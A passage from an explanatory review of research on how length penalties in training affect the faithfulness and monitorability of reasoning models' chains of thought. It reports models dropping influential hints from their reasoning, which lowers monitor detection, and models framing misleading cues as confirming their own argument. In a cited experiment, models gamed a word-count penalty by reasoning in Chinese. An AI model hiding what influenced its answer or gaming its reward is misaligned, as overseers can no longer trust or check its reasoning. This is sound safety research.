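Earlier work at Anthropic, from which the researchers borrowed their hints, found that shorter chains of thought tended to be more faithful. The length penalty might therefore have raised faithfulness simply by making short responses more common. To check this, the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness rate at each response length to calculate what its overall rate would be if its response lengths matched the trained model's.

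Suppose half of the original model's responses are short, and 40% of the short responses and 20% of the long ones are faithful, for an overall faithfulness rate of 30%. If training makes 90% of responses short and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 38%. If the measured rate is 50%, then 12 of the 20 points of improvement have some other cause. In the actual experiment with the strongest penalty, the shift toward shorter responses left about 59% of the increase unexplained. It could explain the other 41%, though the calculation does not prove that it did.

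The researchers could not establish what caused the rest. In the model trained without a penalty, responses that used "wait" more often were more faithful than others of the same length. The researchers suggest that a model may go back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one until it resolves the conflict by citing the hint. But the penalty made "wait" rarer overall, so this is at most part of the explanation.

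A follow-up test gave a similar result. The researchers showed the models their own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant influence, phrasing the question both positively and negatively because models tend to favour "yes" or "no". If the reasoning mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely to answer that it had relied on the hint, even when it read the original model's reasoning instead of its own.

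### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The 2025 team had concluded the opposite, that a length penalty makes reasoning less faithful. They searched the chain of thought for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and counted any match as faithful. The sprint's researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning described the answer as depending on the hint. A response that mentions the professor's preference for B, but adds that the model must work the problem out for itself, counts as faithful under the word search but not under the sprint's test.

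When the sprint's researchers applied both tests to the 2025 models, they got both results. For every kind of hint, faithfulness rose with the penalty when they scored it by dependence. When they scored it by keywords, all but one of the rates matched the 2025 team's within the margin of error. To get that match, they also had to move the hint, because the keyword rate varied considerably between the beginning, middle and end of the prompt. In their own experiments, they mostly put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers.

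Both findings can be true of the same model. These invented figures for 100 switched answers show how:

| Chain of thought | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Says the answer depends on the hint | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions the hint but does not rely on it | 50 | 30 |
| Never mentions the hint | 30 | 40 |

Mentions of the hint fall from 70 to 60, while admissions of depending on it rise from 20 to 30. The model is more candid when it discusses the hint, but it also omits it more often. Admitting dependence is closer to the definition of faithfulness than mentioning the hint, since a response that dismisses a hint and then follows it is misleading. For monitoring, though, omitting the hint may be worse than dismissing it, because a reader can still learn from a dismissed hint that something in the prompt was influencing the answer.

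The set of switched answers also differs from model to model. If training changes which questions a hint can sway, the faithfulness rate can change even if the model is as likely as before to mention the hint on any given question. The improvement was seen mainly in one artificial test on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers shortened Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length and could not go further. They expect the trend to break down at some shorter length, since an empty chain of thought cannot mention a hint.

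### Evidence that hints disappear

In a later experiment, reported in *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, Little (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B with length penalties. Misleading hints influenced the models' answers about as much as before, but the models mentioned the hints much less often. The models kept most of their multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who tracked only tokens and accuracy would have judged the training a success.

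NeuronFeed's summary, *Length Penalties in AI Reasoning Models Reduce Transparency Without Stopping Bias*, reports that mentions of the hint fell by 7 to 35 percentage points and that a monitor's detection rate fell from 60% to 48% for the smaller model and from 69% to 49% for the larger one. It reports the same direction of change on all five sets of questions.

Little's experiment controlled for length by randomly deleting sentences from the original model's reasoning until it was as short as the trained model's. This gives a baseline for how many mentions of the hint would survive by chance. If the original mentions the hint in one sentence and the deletion keeps 30% of sentences, the mention survives 30% of the time. The trained models mentioned the hint far less often than this baseline, so training had apparently made them more likely to drop the hint than a typical sentence.

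The sprint's control also left an effect that length could not explain, but in the opposite direction. The difference in scoring may partly explain this disagreement, because Little's main result concerns mentions. The fall in what a monitor could detect is harder to reconcile with the sprint's result. The form of the penalty may also matter. Little trained the models towards set lengths, while the sprint's penalty compared right answers with one another. No experiment has yet applied both penalties to one model and scored it on the same hints.

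### Three kinds of length pressure compared

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a comparison in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition mathematics, separately with ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's exact target and Kimi k1.5's group-relative penalty. They tested L1 at requested lengths of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, giving 15 combinations of model and setting.

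Their measure of faithfulness is how much a chain of thought helps another model predict what the first will do in a similar case. The predictor might see a patient's record and the model's diagnosis, then guess its diagnosis for a patient who differs only in genetic risk. It guesses once without the chain of thought and once with it. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are its accuracies in the two conditions, the score is

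$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

If reading the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 33%, because the reasoning removed a third of the errors.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and lowered its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But Kimi's penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened the same model's reasoning by 42% without lowering the score.

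Most of the losses came from models giving less consistent answers. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Across the 15 combinations, changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

The clearest case was a diabetes test. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and its responses gave glucose as the deciding factor. With L1 at 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of responses for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed that factor. The score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

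This is a problem for anyone who uses the reasoning to predict the model's behaviour, but it is not the same as hiding a reason. It is unclear how much of it the length pressure caused, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues mainly compare against the original models rather than models trained on the same problems for correctness alone.

### Whether longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, or whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can detect that something in the prompt changed the answer. Their score combines how often the monitor detects a real influence with how often it avoids false alarms, and higher is better.

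In one test, the prompt revealed a user's opinions, and the model might adjust its advice to suit them. No model's score fell by more than 0.08 after training, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The short responses still tended to begin by summarizing the user's views, which takes only a sentence.

The other test used 150 medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a statement that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. L1 at 512 tokens lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

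The L1 results help to separate the effect of length from that of training, because the three settings use the same trained weights and differ only in the length that the prompt requests. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B's monitorability fell little at 3,000 tokens and progressively more at 1,000 and 512, so asking for longer reasoning did make this model easier to monitor. Predictability did not recover in the same way. At the 3,000-token setting, Olmo3-7B's predictability score was still 18 points below the original model's, although its responses averaged only about 1,000 tokens.

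Comparing different models by length would be misleading. On the medical questions, Olmo3-7B at L1's lowest setting wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 to Qwen3-8B's 0.83. The drop in score had a correlation of 0.68 with how far a model's reasoning had shrunk from its original length. A developer should therefore compare a shortened model with its own earlier version instead of setting one minimum length for all models.

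Responses failed to disclose the cue's influence in two ways. At L1's lowest setting, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the cue, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument, for example by writing that colleagues "correctly identify" the cued answer. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count all of these cases as faithful.

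A length penalty can also change the language a model reasons in. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but some models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. They probably switched because Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by their spaces would find very few. Counting tokens would close this loophole, but a monitor would still need to read the language the model uses.
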